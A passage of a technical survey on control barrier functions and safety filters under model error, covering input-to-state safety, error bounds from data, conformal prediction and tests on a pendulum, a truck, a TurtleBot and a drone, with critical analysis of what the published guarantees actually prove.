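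h ≥ −εδ²/(4α) at all times.

The set on which this holds is the original safe set plus a margin that is zero when δ = 0 and grows with the square of δ. In the example of Kolathaya and Ames, setting ε = 1 changes the command from u = 0 to u = −x². A disturbance of size 1, which previously sent x to infinity, can now take x no further than 2.25. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses the same construction.

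One advantage over the robust barrier is that δ doesn't appear in the filter. If the disturbance is twice what the engineer estimated, there is still a guarantee, but with a margin four times as wide, whereas a robust barrier gives no stated guarantee once the disturbance exceeds its δ.

The added term can also do more than the formula guarantees. It fully offsets the worst disturbance wherever |L_g h| ≥ εδ. *Input-to-State Safe Backstepping* (Cohen, Ong and Ames, 2026) shows that the original set stays invariant if |L_g h| exceeds εδ everywhere on its edge. The pendulum does not meet this condition for any ε, because L_g h = 0 at two points on the edge of its ellipse.

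A tiny ε makes the margin negligible, but it can also keep a system very safe at the expense of moving it far from where it should come to rest. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a small test system that should come to rest at x₁ = 1. The added term moves the resting point to x₁ = 2 when ε = 1, and to x₁ = 11 when ε = 0.1.

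Their remedy is to let ε depend on h, for example as

ε(h) = ε₀·e^(λh),

with positive ε₀ and λ. Deep inside the safe set ε is large and the extra term hardly matters, while near the edge and beyond it ε is small and the term is strong. The guaranteed level, written h*, is then the solution of h* = −ε(h*)·δ²/(4α). The proof requires only that ε never decreases as h grows.

### The pendulum with a push

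Alan and colleagues test this on their inverted pendulum with δ = 0.75 N·m. The disturbing torque pushes one way for five seconds, stops for five, then pushes the other way for five.

The ordinary filter fails to keep the pendulum inside the ellipse. When the pendulum is at rest on the edge, the filter allows a torque that only just holds it there, so an outward push of 0.75 N·m makes h fall at 0.75 per second. In the simulation, the pendulum goes far outside the ellipse. A worst-case calculation puts the lower limit on h at about −57, but the ellipse at that value extends to a lean of 126 degrees, by which point the pendulum has already fallen over.

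With the added term and ε = 0.15, the formula gives

h ≥ −0.15 × 0.75²/(4 × 0.2) ≈ −0.105.

This enlarges the ellipse by about 5% in every direction and raises the greatest possible lean from 0.289 to 0.304 radians, an increase of less than one degree. Setting ε₀ = 0.5 and λ = 12 gives nearly the same level. With ε₀ = 4 and λ = 3, the level is −0.55 and the ellipse is about a quarter larger than the original.

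Two filters with the same guarantee can behave very differently. At θ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, where h = 0.24, the torques are:

| Filter | Torque sent |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | −3.02 N·m |
| Robust, δ = 0.75 | −3.77 N·m |
| Input-to-state safe, ε = 0.15 everywhere | −13.7 N·m |
| Input-to-state safe, ε₀ = 0.5, λ = 12 | −3.20 N·m |

The constant-ε filter requires more than three times the torque of the robust filter, although of the two, only the robust filter guarantees that the state stays in the original set. The varying-ε filter adds only 0.18 N·m at this state, because ε has risen to about 8.9. Alan and colleagues simulated both input-to-state safe filters, and both kept the pendulum inside the original ellipse. The constant-ε filter drove it more directly towards upright, while the varying-ε filter let it come close to the ellipse's edge.

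### The truck that braked too late

Alan and colleagues then applied the method to an International ProStar+ tractor without a trailer, a truck in Class 8, the heaviest class on American roads. A human steered while the software controlled the engine and brakes. The truck had to follow another vehicle that broadcast its position, speed and acceleration by radio.

The state consists of the gap D between the vehicles, the truck's speed v and the leader's speed v_L. The barrier function is the gap minus a required gap:

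h = D − (2 + 1.1v + 0.6v_L + 0.03v² − 0.03v·v_L − 0.03v_L²),

in metres and metres per second. When both vehicles travel at 16 m/s, about 58 km/h, the required gap is 21.5 m. At standstill it is 2 m. The command is the truck's acceleration, and the model assumes that the truck accelerates or brakes exactly as commanded. The constant α is 0.1 per second.

The original controller was a cruise control designed for comfort and fuel economy. When the lead vehicle braked hard from 16 m/s in simulation, this controller avoided a crash but let h fall below zero. In the same simulation, the safety filter braked harder and kept h positive.

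For the road tests, the researchers recorded a hard braking manoeuvre once and streamed the recording to the truck as if it came from the vehicle ahead, so the lead vehicle's motion was the same in every run. They computed h from the recording, and a physical vehicle imitated the motion to make the result visible. Both the cruise control and the safety filter consistently violated the limit.

The cause was a lag between the commanded and the actual acceleration. A drive-by-wire system converts each acceleration command into a torque, and the engine and brakes take time to produce it. The model left this out. During hard braking commands, the difference between command and response reached about 4 m/s². Alan and colleagues treated this difference as a disturbance d rather than modeling the brakes in detail. They set δ = 4.5 m/s² to leave some room and added the extra term to the filter. When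 they fed the recorded disturbance into the simulation, it reproduced the failures seen on the road, and the retuned filter kept h positive.

They then tested nine combinations of ε₀ and λ on the road, with three runs each. The table shows seven of the combinations. The last column shows how far beyond the cruise control's 25 m target the truck's distance from the leader settled during steady driving.

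| ε₀ | λ | Guaranteed minimum h* | Measured minimum h | Extra following distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0 | −40.50 m | +22.09 m | 25.4 m |
| 4 | 0 | −202.50 m | +1.02 m | 4.7 m |
| 5 | 0 | −253.13 m | −0.45 m | 3.5 m |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | −7.01 m | +0.78 m | 4.3 m |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | −5.64 m | −1.03 m | 2.2 m |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −4.38 m | +0.35 m | 4.7 m |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.80 m | −1.27 m | 2.2 m |

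With five of the nine settings, the truck stayed within the original limit in every run. One of these, ε₀ = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, made it follow about 5 m farther back. This is a success, since the same truck had consistently failed with the ordinary filter, and the repair took one extra term and two numbers.

A robust barrier would have been a poor choice here. It would have to allow for an error of 4.5 m/s² at every moment, including steady cruising, when the real error is small. With the same α, it would hold the truck about 93 m behind the leader at 16 m/s.

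### How much of the truck's safety was proved?

The proof guarantees much less than the measured column suggests. With ε = 4 and λ = 0, the guarantee is h ≥ −202.5 m. The required gap at these speeds is a few tens of metres at most, so the guarantee would hold even if the truck were far in front of the vehicle it is following. The setting worked well on the road, but the theorem gives no reason to trust it. Alan and colleagues themselves say that the guarantees with λ = 0 are nearly meaningless. They also found that this setting behaved almost identically to the one with ε₀ = 0.8 and λ = 0.25, although its guaranteed level is about 29 times as deep.

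Even with the best setting, the proof doesn't rule out a collision. The required gap at standstill is 2 m, so the bumpers touch at h = −2 m, and the proof guarantees only h ≥ −4.38 m. In the tests, h never fell below −1.27 m, the lowest value in the table, so the gap was always at least 0.73 m.

The guarantee and the measurements can even move in opposite directions. Raising λ from 0.4 to 0.5 improved the guaranteed level from −4.38 m to −3.80 m, but the measured minimum fell from +0.35 m to −1.27 m. In the formula for ε(h), a larger λ makes ε smaller where h is negative, so the filter corrects more strongly once the truck is too close. It also makes ε larger where h is positive, so the filter starts braking later. The guaranteed level depends only on the first effect, so tuning the truck by maximising h* would have made it less safe on this test.

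A buffer would make the guarantee useful. If the engineer raises the constant in the required gap from 2 m to 4.5 m and changes nothing else, the same proof rules out contact at every speed. The extra 2.5 m seems small, and it is the calculated buffer that Kolathaya and Ames were looking for.

But the proof then depends on the bound δ being correct, and there is little evidence that it is. Its value, 4.5 m/s², is about an eighth more than the largest error in a handful of runs, all with the ordinary filter, the same recorded leader and no trailer. If the error comes from lag, its size depends on how abruptly the controller brakes, and the retuned filter can brake more abruptly than the ordinary one. In that case d depends partly on the filter and can't be treated as an outside disturbance with a fixed limit.

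Alan and colleagues also checked the barrier condition by plotting it over a range of states rather than proving it formally. This matters less than it may seem, because the plot covers states where L_g h = 0, and for leader speeds up to 20 m/s the truck is reversing at more than 8 m/s in all of them. When the truck drives forwards, braking always affects h, so some amount of braking always satisfies the condition.

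The check does not establish whether the truck can brake as hard as the filter commands. Suppose both vehicles travel at 16 m/s with exactly the required gap, and the leader brakes at 10 m/s², the strongest braking the design allows for. The ordinary filter commands a deceleration of 5.3 m/s². The extra term with ε₀ = 0.5 raises this to 8.5 m/s², about the most that good tyres can deliver on a dry road.

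### Errors that grow with the command

The derivation requires the error to have a fixed bound and to enter the dynamics where the command does. A change in mass often meets the second requirement but not the first, because the resulting error grows with the command. If the pendulum weighs 2.5 kg but is modeled as 2 kg, the motor's torque has only 80% of its expected effect, so d = −0.2u in the notation above. The size of the error is 0.6 N·m at a torque of 3 N·m and 4 N·m at a torque of 20 N·m. Making the filter more cautious increases the torque, which increases the error.

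Buch, Liao and Seiler (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Sector-Bounded Uncertainties*, handle this case by bounding the error as a fraction of the command. Suppose the plant receives between 80% and 120% of what the filter sends. The worst case then costs 0.2·|L_g h|·|u|, and the constraint becomes

L_f h + L_g h·u − 0.2·|L_g h|·|u| ≥ −αh.

At θ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, this filter sends −3.77 N·m, 80% of which is the −3.02 N·m that the pendulum needs. With several commands, the quadratic program becomes a *second-order cone program*, which is slightly harder to solve, but standard software can still do it while the machine runs. The method assumes that the error depends only on the present command.

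Another approach treats the mass itself as the unknown. *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (Dawson, Qin and colleagues, 2021) imposes the safety condition at every corner of a set of possible parameter values. This is enough when the dynamics depend linearly on the parameters, because a condition that holds at the corners then holds everywhere between them. The pendulum's equation is linear in one over the mass, so for a mass between 2 and 2.5 kg the filter needs two constraints, one for each end of the range. When the pendulum is at rest on the edge, they require torques of 4.95 and 6.19 N·m, and the filter applies the larger.

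Dawson and colleagues learn their barriers with neural networks and test them in simulation with randomly varied parameters. They report safety rates of 100% for four tasks and 83% for a fifth, a drone moving in two dimensions. The networks satisfied the condition at most states but not all, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. Dawson and colleagues concede that good test results don't replace rigorous verification.

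Poor tyre grip is a harder case. On an icy road, a truck may be able to brake at 3 m/s² at most. If the filter commands 5, the error is 2, and if it commands 8, the error is 5. Commanding harder braking only increases the error, so no choice of ε helps. The designer has to choose a safe set that the truck can stay within under the worst grip it may meet, which means much longer gaps. *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) poses the problem as finding commands within the actuators' limits that keep the system safe for every permitted disturbance.

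Unmodelled flexing causes trouble because the present error depends on the whole history of commands, as it did with the truck's brakes. A robot arm that bends slightly keeps vibrating after the motor has stopped, and a filter that makes abrupt corrections can add to the vibration. Buch and colleagues mention a more general method for unmodelled dynamics, including delay and lag. It uses *integral quadratic constraints*, which limit the error accumulated over time in relation to the commands. They note that it tends to produce even more conservative motion than their own method.

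### Errors that the command cannot cancel

Cohen, Ong and Ames call a disturbance *matched* when the command could cancel it directly if its value were known. This includes every disturbance that fits the form u + d. A disturbance that enters elsewhere is *unmatched*, and they describe guaranteeing safety against it as a key remaining challenge.

Matched disturbances are easy to handle because they act on h through the same slope L_g h as the command. Where L_g h is zero, neither the command nor the disturbance affects the rate of change of h. A function that passes the CBF test without disturbances therefore also passes it with them, for any ε.

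To see how this fails, put the pendulum on the deck of a slowly rolling ship and measure ω relative to the deck. The lean now changes at the rate

dθ/dt = ω + w,

where w is the roll rate of the deck. For simplicity, ignore the effect of the deck's acceleration on the pendulum. The motor acts on ω and cannot cancel w directly. On the line ω = −θ, where the motor has no leverage on h, the roll still changes h at a rate of 24|θ| for each unit of w. The added term has to use this slope in place of L_g h, and the CBF test becomes

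0.2 + 21.6θ² > 576θ²/ε.

This holds for every θ only if ε is at least 26.7, so the designer can no longer shrink the margin at will. For roll rates up to 0.1 rad/s, the best guarantee is h ≥ −0.33. For rates up to 0.3 rad/s, it is h ≥ −3, which corresponds to an ellipse twice the original size.

The robust barrier does better for small disturbances, but it also has a limit. It keeps the original ellipse safe for roll rates up to 0.173 rad/s. Above that rate, the ellipse contains states where h may fall faster than the condition permits, whatever torque is applied.

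Improving on these figures requires a different h. Cohen and colleagues construct one by *backstepping*, a technique that treats one part of the state as if it were the command for another part. For the pendulum, the first step is to pretend that ω is the command and choose a speed that keeps the lean within limits despite the roll. The second step subtracts a penalty for departing from that speed. The ellipse turns out to have exactly this form already, because

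1 − 16θ² − 4ω² − 8θω = (1 − 12θ²) − 4(ω + θ)².

The first bracket limits the lean, and the preferred speed is −θ. This also explains the cross term that made the function valid.

If the designer makes the preferred speed −3θ, the pendulum returns three times as fast where the motor lacks leverage, and ε can be as low as 8.3. For a roll rate of 0.1 rad/s, the guarantee improves from −0.33 to −0.10. But the new safe set is stricter. At a lean of 0.2 rad, the old set allows the pendulum to be at rest, while the new one requires it to be moving back at 0.24 rad/s or more. Cohen and colleagues also relax the test so that it applies only on the edge of the set and outside it. They extend the construction to drones, which must tilt before they can accelerate sideways, but all their demonstrations are simulations.

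Other methods handle unmatched errors by estimating them. A *disturbance observer* compares the model's predicted motion with the actual motion and infers the disturbance from the difference. *Disturbance Observer-based Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2022) treats systems whose equations form a chain, with the disturbance entering the first equation and the command entering the last. *Disturbance Observers for Robust Safety-critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2022) applies an observer to a simulated truck, using recorded data in which the lead vehicle brakes hard on a steep descent. The truck stayed safe, but the paper leaves errors in g, such as a wrong mass, for future work.

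An observer needs time to catch up when the disturbance changes suddenly. Wang, Xiao and Zhang (2025), in *Disturbance Rejection Control Barrier Functions*, criticise existing methods of handling unmatched disturbances for relying heavily on the disturbance varying smoothly. Their own method covers any bounded disturbance, and one version needs no information about the disturbance. So far they have tested it only in simulation.

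## Can data supply a trustworthy bound on the model's error?

Nearly every guarantee in the previous section depends on an error bound δ. For the truck, δ was just the largest error in a few test runs, rounded up. Better methods use a theorem to derive the bound from measurements, but each theorem requires an assumption that the measurements cannot confirm.

Data alone cannot bound the model's error, because engineers can measure the error at only finitely many states and it could take any value at the others. Schön, Zhong and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Learning of Safety Barriers*, point out that formal reasoning about unknown dynamics also needs some information about how regular the dynamics are. That information can be a limit on how steeply the error changes, or a class of functions that contains the error. A third approach uses neither, but assumes that future errors resemble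 past ones.

### A grid of samples and a limit on the slope

A function has *Lipschitz constant* L if its values at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. Suppose the pendulum's pivot has an unknown friction torque that depends only on the lean. An engineer measures the torque every 0.02 rad across the range, so every lean is within 0.01 rad of a measured one, and she never finds more than 0.5 N·m. If L is 10 N·m per radian, the torque cannot exceed 0.5 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.6 N·m anywhere in the range, so δ = 0.6 is a valid bound even at untested leans.

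If a worn patch in the bearing raises L to 100, the bound becomes 1.5 N·m. The measurements can be identical in both cases, because a narrow bump fits between two grid points. The samples only show that L is at least as large as the steepest slope between them, though that slope is commonly used as the estimate of L. If a cable catches at some angle and the torque jumps, no finite L is correct.

The same reasoning can carry a certificate from one system to another. Nadali, Trivedi and Zamani (2024), in *Transfer of Safety Controllers Through Learning Deep Inverse Dynamics Model*, start from a barrier certificate B that falls by at least η at every time step of the original system. If the changed system's next state is within Δ of the expected one and B has Lipschitz constant L_B, then B differs from its expected value by at most L_B·Δ. B therefore still never rises, provided that L_B·Δ ≤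 η. They bound Δ with samples plus a Lipschitz allowance for the gaps between samples, and train a new controller to meet the condition. Without this step, as they change a pendulum's weight and length, the old certificate fails first at a few states and then over larger regions.

The number of samples in a grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 samples per variable, a grid over the pendulum's two variables has 10,000 samples, and one over the 36 variables of Oh and colleagues' four-legged robot would have 10⁷².

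### Using a simulator as the source of data

Simulators make large grids affordable, at least for small systems. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, compare a simple model with a detailed simulator that includes random effects such as sensor noise. Their *simulation-gap function* γ(x, u) is an upper limit, for each state and command, on the distance between the simple model's next state and the simulator's average next state. They compute it as follows:

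1. Cover the state space with sample points so that every state is within a distance ε of one.
2. At each point, try every available command in the simulator many times and average the results.
3. Fit a simple formula that lies above all the measured differences and is as low as possible.
4. Add a Lipschitz allowance for the states between the points and another allowance for averaging a finite number of runs.

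The controller then treats γ as the size of a disturbance, which may vary with the state and command.

The main test used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, on a simulated 4-by-4-metre floor with obstacles. In 1,000 runs from the same starting point, the robot never hit anything. A controller built on the group's earlier gap function, which ignored randomness, had 44 collisions in 1,000 runs.

This is a clear improvement, but the theorem covers only the average trajectory. A robot that drifts into the left wall in half its runs and into the right wall in the other half has an average trajectory straight down the middle. The theorem does not rule out such behaviour, though nobody observed it here.

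Some of the published numbers are also hard to interpret. The bound on the position error is about 0.11 m per step of 0.01 s, but the robot at full speed moves only 0.01 m in that time. No controller could steer reliably against an error that large at every step, so either the bound is far too loose or the numbers contain a mistake. The reported running time is also puzzling. A cover with ε = 0.017 needs at least 4.9 million states, and simulating 441 commands 1,000 times each from every state takes about two trillion steps. That would take far longer than the reported 8.7 hours on a desktop computer, so some shortcut must have reduced the work, perhaps one based on the fact that a robot on a flat floor moves the same way wherever it stands.

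The most important limit is that the second system, the simulator, is also a model. If the simulator's floor has more grip than the real one, γ does not include that difference. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the simulator is close to reality and leave measuring the gap with real-world data to future work.

### Gaussian processes and their confidence bands

A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model of an unknown function. Given measurements at some states, it computes a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every state x. The standard deviation is small near the measurements and grows with distance from them. A *kernel*, a formula chosen beforehand, determines how strongly a measurement at one state affects the prediction at another.

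If the measurements are free of noise, the true error d(x) satisfies

|d(x) − μ(x)| ≤ b·σ(x) at every x,

where b limits how complicated d is, measured by a norm that comes with the kernel. With noisy measurements the multiplier is larger, and the band holds with a chosen probability.

The band widens with distance from the data. With a standard kernel (typical size 1 N·m, length scale 0.1 rad) and a single measurement of the pendulum's friction, σ is 0.10 N·m at 0.01 rad from the measurement and 0.80 N·m at 0.1 rad. If b = 2, the friction is within 0.2 N·m of the prediction at the nearer point and within 1.6 N·m at the farther one. A filter that uses this band therefore brakes harder or steers wider in unfamiliar conditions, without an extra rule.

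The bound assumes that d belongs to the class of functions the kernel defines and has a norm of at most b. Schön and colleagues regard this as more flexible than a Lipschitz constant, because the right kernel can approximate a wide range of functions. But as with L, measurements can only give a lower bound on b. The length scale usually comes from the same data. If all the samples miss a sharp feature, the fit tends to produce a long length scale and a narrow band that is wrong at that feature.

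Schön and colleagues also work with kernels. Their theorem needs a radius around the estimated dynamics large enough to include the true dynamics. They report that the formulas for this radius tend to be far too conservative, so people often set it by hand or calibrate it on data. They also note that two well-known applications of Gaussian processes to barrier functions assume that the effect of the command, the function g, is already known. An error band built on that assumption would not account for a motor that delivers only 80% of its torque.

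### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* ranks a trained model's errors in fresh tests and uses the ranking to bound the next error. It doesn't need a slope limit or a function class.

Suppose the fresh tests of a pendulum model give nine errors, in N·m:

0.12, 0.18, 0.21, 0.25, 0.30, 0.34, 0.41, 0.52, 0.75.

If the tenth error arises in the same way as these nine, it is as likely as any of the others to be the largest of the ten. The chance that it exceeds 0.75 is therefore at most one in ten, so 0.75 N·m is a 90% bound. With n errors sorted from smallest to largest, the bound for probability 1 − α is the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 80%, that is position 8, which gives 0.52 N·m. A 95% bound would require a tenth error, so nine tests are too few. A 99% bound takes at least 99 tests.

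This works for any model and any distribution of errors, though a bad model gets a large bound. It assumes *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the ten errors is equally likely. A machine that changes over time violates this assumption. If a motor loses strength as it heats up, so that each new error is larger than all earlier ones, the "90%" bound is wrong every time.

The 90% is also an average over possible sets of calibration tests. An engineer may happen to get nine small errors. With nine tests, there is a 13% chance (0.8⁹) that fewer than 80% of future errors will fall within the largest error observed. More tests reduce this risk, but they don't correct for a lack of exchangeability.

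### A small drone in the wind

*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction while the machine is running. A neural network learns the difference between a simple model and the observed motion, and conformal prediction gives a bound D on the network's remaining error. The filter is a robust barrier that allows for any error up to D. In the basic design, the filter runs 100 times a second, and the software updates the bound 10 times a second and the network about twice a second.

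Pan and colleagues acknowledge that exchangeability is too strong an assumption for data from a moving machine, and use a weighted version of conformal prediction that counts recent errors more than older ones. This helps when conditions change slowly. But in the general theory of weighted conformal prediction, the guaranteed coverage falls by an amount that depends on how far the distribution of errors has drifted, and nobody knows that drift in advance. Pan and colleagues state their guarantee without subtracting this amount.

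Sensors also do not measure the model's error directly. The method estimates it from the change in state between two samples, which amplifies noise. At 120 samples a second, a mistake of 1 cm/s in the change of velocity appears as an acceleration error of 1.2 m/s². Pan and colleagues therefore also prove a bound that avoids this estimate, but it requires Lipschitz constants for the true error and for the motion. In one simulation with a changing disturbance, the filter with this bound kept the robot 2.6 m from the obstacle's surface on average, compared with 1.6 m for a plain robust filter and 0.2 to 0.4 m for the version with the estimated errors. The more rigorous bound thus removed the benefit of learning in that simulation. The drone experiments used the estimated errors.

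The drone weighed 38 grams and flew a figure of eight around two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 m/s. A motion-capture system supplied its position, so errors of perception played little part. The filter had to keep it at least 1 m from each obstacle's centre, and the target for the conformal bound was 90%. The results are averages over five trials, with flights of 150 seconds:

| Filter | Time outside the safe set | Average distance from the limit |
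| --- | --- | --- |
| Robust barrier | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
| Adaptive barrier, error of a fixed form (two versions) | 53% | 0.06 m |
| Neural Barriers, learning starts after 4 s of data | 1.43% | 0.18 m |
| Neural Barriers, learning starts after 20 s of data | 0.38% | 0.16 m |
| Neural Barriers, pre-trained once | 0.41% | 0.14 m |
| Neural Barriers, pre-trained twice | 1.38% | 0.12 m |

Neural Barriers did far better than the adaptive filters, which assume that the error has a known form with a few unknown coefficients. It also let the drone fly closer to the obstacles than the robust barrier did. But under it the drone spent between 0.6 and 2.1 seconds of a flight outside the safe set, compared with about 0.1 seconds under the robust barrier. If a crash is expensive, the robust barrier looks like the better choice, even though it is less sophisticated.

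### Every state, a random state or a random run

The methods above support different kinds of claim, and papers do not always keep them apart.

- **Every state.** If the Lipschitz constant is right, the bound holds at all states in the region at once. The same goes for a Gaussian-process band with the right kernel and multiplier.
- **A random state.** A conformal bound on single errors holds for the next error with, say, 90% probability, if that error arises as the calibration errors did.
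- **A random run.** With some probability, the bound holds, or the system stays safe, for the whole of the next run.

People who use a machine care mostly about whether it stays safe for a whole run. Pan and colleagues describe their method as giving safety at all times with the chosen probability, but the conformal bound covers only one prediction at a time. Their simulations used a target of 60%. If errors were independent from step to step, a 60% bound would have a 0.6% chance of holding for ten steps in a row, which is a tenth of a second. The simulated robot still never left its safe set. A bound that is too small does harm only if the robot is near the edge of that set and the error pushes it outward, so the 60% figure explains very little about why the robot stayed safe.

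The TurtleBot result has a similar problem. Sangeerth and colleagues give a 95.95% guarantee for the gap function over all states and commands. Their proof bounds the chance of a misleading average at one state and one command, then uses this as a bound for all of them together. One of these bounds is 0.28%, and adding it up over the 441 commands at a single state already gives more than 100%, so the joint guarantee doesn't follow.

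The simplest way to bound the error over a whole run is to calibrate on whole runs. An engineer can record the largest error in each of nine complete runs and use the largest of those nine values as the bound. If a tenth run is exchangeable with the first nine, its error stays within the bound throughout the run with 90% probability. The drawback is that an hour-long run provides only one value for calibration instead of 360,000.

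A *stochastic barrier certificate* obtains a claim about runs by calculation. B is never negative, is at most η at the start and at least 1 at every unsafe state, and its expected value rises by at most c per step. After T steps the expected value is at most η + cT. Reaching an unsafe state with high probability would require a higher expected value than that, so the probability of staying safe throughout is at least

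1 − (η + cT).

Schön and colleagues then add a separate confidence level for the data. They conclude that, with confidence 1 − ρ over the samples, a run is safe with at least the stated probability. The distinction between confidence and probability matters because misleading samples would give every run the same wrong certificate, and more runs wouldn't average out the error.

Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, compute the same kind of bound for a neural network that predicts a system's motion. Their proof covers the network's predictions plus random noise of a known size. It has no term for the difference between the network and the physical system, so it needs a separate bound on that error before it applies to the physical system.

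Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) include a term for model error in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, PECTS, learns a barrier function h and a group of neural networks that each predict the average and spread of the next state. A planner generates many sequences of commands, simulates them with the networks, and rejects or repairs those for which h might fall too fast. It then carries out the first command of the remaining sequence with the highest predicted reward and plans again. They show that the barrier condition holds on the real system if each command has enough slack to cover the errors in the predicted average and spread. However, they assume limits on these errors rather than deriving them from data.

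Kaypak and colleagues also bound the probability of leaving the safe set within K steps. In a simulated car run, an older bound stayed close to 100% throughout, which made it useless. Their new bound was near zero for K = 25, which is half a second, but for K = 40 to 50 it rose when the car came near a wall. This is partly because the formula multiplies the current value of h by 0.95 for each step, which leaves 28% of it after 25 steps and almost none after the 1,000 steps of a full 20-second episode. The calculation also used the true distribution of the noise, which is available only in a simulation.

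In tests, PECTS was the only method with no safety violations in any of the six tasks. The next-best method had none in five tasks but violated the limits in 10.5% of episodes in the sixth. These results support PECTS much better than the half-second bound does.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system has completed n independent runs without a failure, and p is the true probability of failure per run. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

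p ≈ 3/n,

so 3/n is a 95% upper limit on the failure rate. The TurtleBot's 1,000 runs without a collision give a limit of 0.3%, for that starting point and that simulator. Kaypak and colleagues ran five trained policies on the same 200 episodes per task. Counting all 1,000 runs as independent would give 0.3% again, but counting only the distinct episodes gives 1.5%.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) discuss a self-driving car that has driven a million miles without a human taking over. They say its failure rate is probably less than one per million miles in the same conditions. The confidence in that claim is about 63%, and the 95% upper limit is three failures per million miles. They add that the claim may stop being true if human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

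Converting a rate per step into a rate per mission gives worse news. If a policy is provably safe in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, then Dalrymple and colleagues put the probability that the policy is safe for n steps at no less than

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Even with ε as small as 10⁻⁶, the guarantee weakens quickly over time. A controller that runs 100 times a second takes 360,000 steps in an hour, and (1 − 10⁻⁶)³⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.70, so the guarantee is only about 70% for an hour and less than 6% for an eight-hour shift. The stochastic barrier's guarantee weakens in much the same way, and with η = 0.01 and c = 10⁻⁶ it is 63% for an hour and zero after two and three-quarter hours.

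To guarantee 99.9% safety for an hour, ε must be below about 3 × 10⁻⁹. Showing this by testing alone would take about a billion independent steps without an error, or 3,000 hours. Under the 3/n rule, testing the finished system directly would also take 3,000 hours, so a purely statistical error bound saves no testing here.

These figures are lower limits, and the actual probability of staying safe may be much higher, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to an accident. Errors also tend to cluster, since a patch of ice affects hundreds of steps in a row. If each error lasts one second, a rate of 10⁻⁶ per step means only 0.0036 episodes per hour, and the hourly guarantee rises from 70% to 99.6%. It is therefore worth measuring how often episodes of error begin, as well as the fraction of steps on which the model is wrong.

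### When the policy decides where the data come from

All the statistical bounds assume that the machine will meet conditions like those in the data, but the policy largely determines which conditions it meets. A truck that has always followed at 40 metres has produced data about gentle braking. If its owner installs a policy that follows at 20 metres, the truck will brake harder and more often. The model's past errors can then stop being representative of its new ones, even if the road, the truck and the traffic stay the same.

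One of the main advantages of a safety filter is that its proof still holds after the policy is retrained, provided the bound δ on the model's error holds at every state. If δ is instead a conformal bound calibrated on one policy's driving, its guarantee doesn't carry over to a new policy, so the engineer has to collect new data after every update.

Optimisation makes the problem worse because it can select for errors. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 equally good manoeuvres and picks the one with the best predicted result. The predictions differ only because of the model's errors, so the planner picks the manoeuvre with the most favourable error. If the errors are independent and a bound covers 99% of them, the chance that the chosen manoeuvre's error falls outside the bound is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%.

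Real manoeuvres differ in quality, so the effect is usually weaker than this, but the structure is common. PECTS chooses the most rewarding sequence among those that pass its safety check, and a dangerous shortcut passes if the networks wrongly predict that it is safe. A policy trained by trial and error can find such shortcuts too, even without explicit planning, because training reinforces whatever earns reward.

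This objection does not apply to a bound that holds at every state. If the friction torque is below 0.6 N·m at every lean, no policy can find a lean where it is higher. The objection applies fully only to claims about random states or random runs. But a bound for every state needs a known Lipschitz constant or function class, and a policy that searches widely is likely to find states where that assumption fails.

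One response is to keep updating the bound during operation, as Neural Barriers does. The drone's calibration set holds one second of flight, or 120 errors. If the errors suddenly grow, about 12 new ones are enough to raise an unweighted 90% bound. Collecting them takes a tenth of a second, and the next update may come up to another tenth later. This is fast enough for gradual changes and many sudden ones, but it cannot help in the first moments of a new condition, before the machine has collected data there. If a vehicle meets a sheet of ice just before a bend, a tenth of a second may be too late.

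Another response is to penalise the policy for going where the model is uncertain. With a Gaussian process, the designer can subtract a multiple of σ(x) from the predicted reward. PECTS uses a stricter safety check, which requires a larger safety margin when a network predicts a wide spread and tests simulated motions using networks chosen at random from the ensemble. A sequence of actions is more likely to fail this check when the networks' predictions differ. Both methods discourage the policy from exploiting model errors that show up as uncertainty. However, networks trained on the same data can all make the same error, which their spread may not reveal. A reward penalty also doesn't stop the policy from entering uncertain regions if the predicted reward there is high enough.

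The most thorough response is to forbid the policy from leaving the region where the data support the model. The designer treats the edge of that region as if it were an obstacle and builds a barrier around it. In 2021, Luo and Ma, in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, developed a method along these lines called CRABS. It starts with a policy that is safe but achieves almost nothing, and then repeats four steps:

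1. Collect data inside the certified region. If none of the exploratory actions tried keeps the system inside, use the certified policy's action.
2. Train several models of the dynamics on all the data so far.
3. Train a barrier certificate that holds for every model's prediction, while encouraging the certified region to grow.
4. Improve the policy, subject to the certificate.

The region can expand as the models improve, because their predictions then differ less near its edge. Luo and Ma tested CRABS on pendulum and cart tasks with two to four state variables, including some where high rewards require going close to the limit. CRABS had no safety violations during training, while earlier methods needed at least 80 unsafe trajectories even on a simple pendulum.

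This approach answers the objection better than the other responses because a new policy must be certified before it is used. But the certificate is reliable only if the set of predictions in the third step contains the true next state. CRABS roughly approximates this set with the average predictions of its models. Luo and Ma call it an open question how to get a model with theoretically reliable error bounds, especially when the data distribution shifts. The problem is most serious at the edge of the region, where data are scarcest and exploration is most useful.

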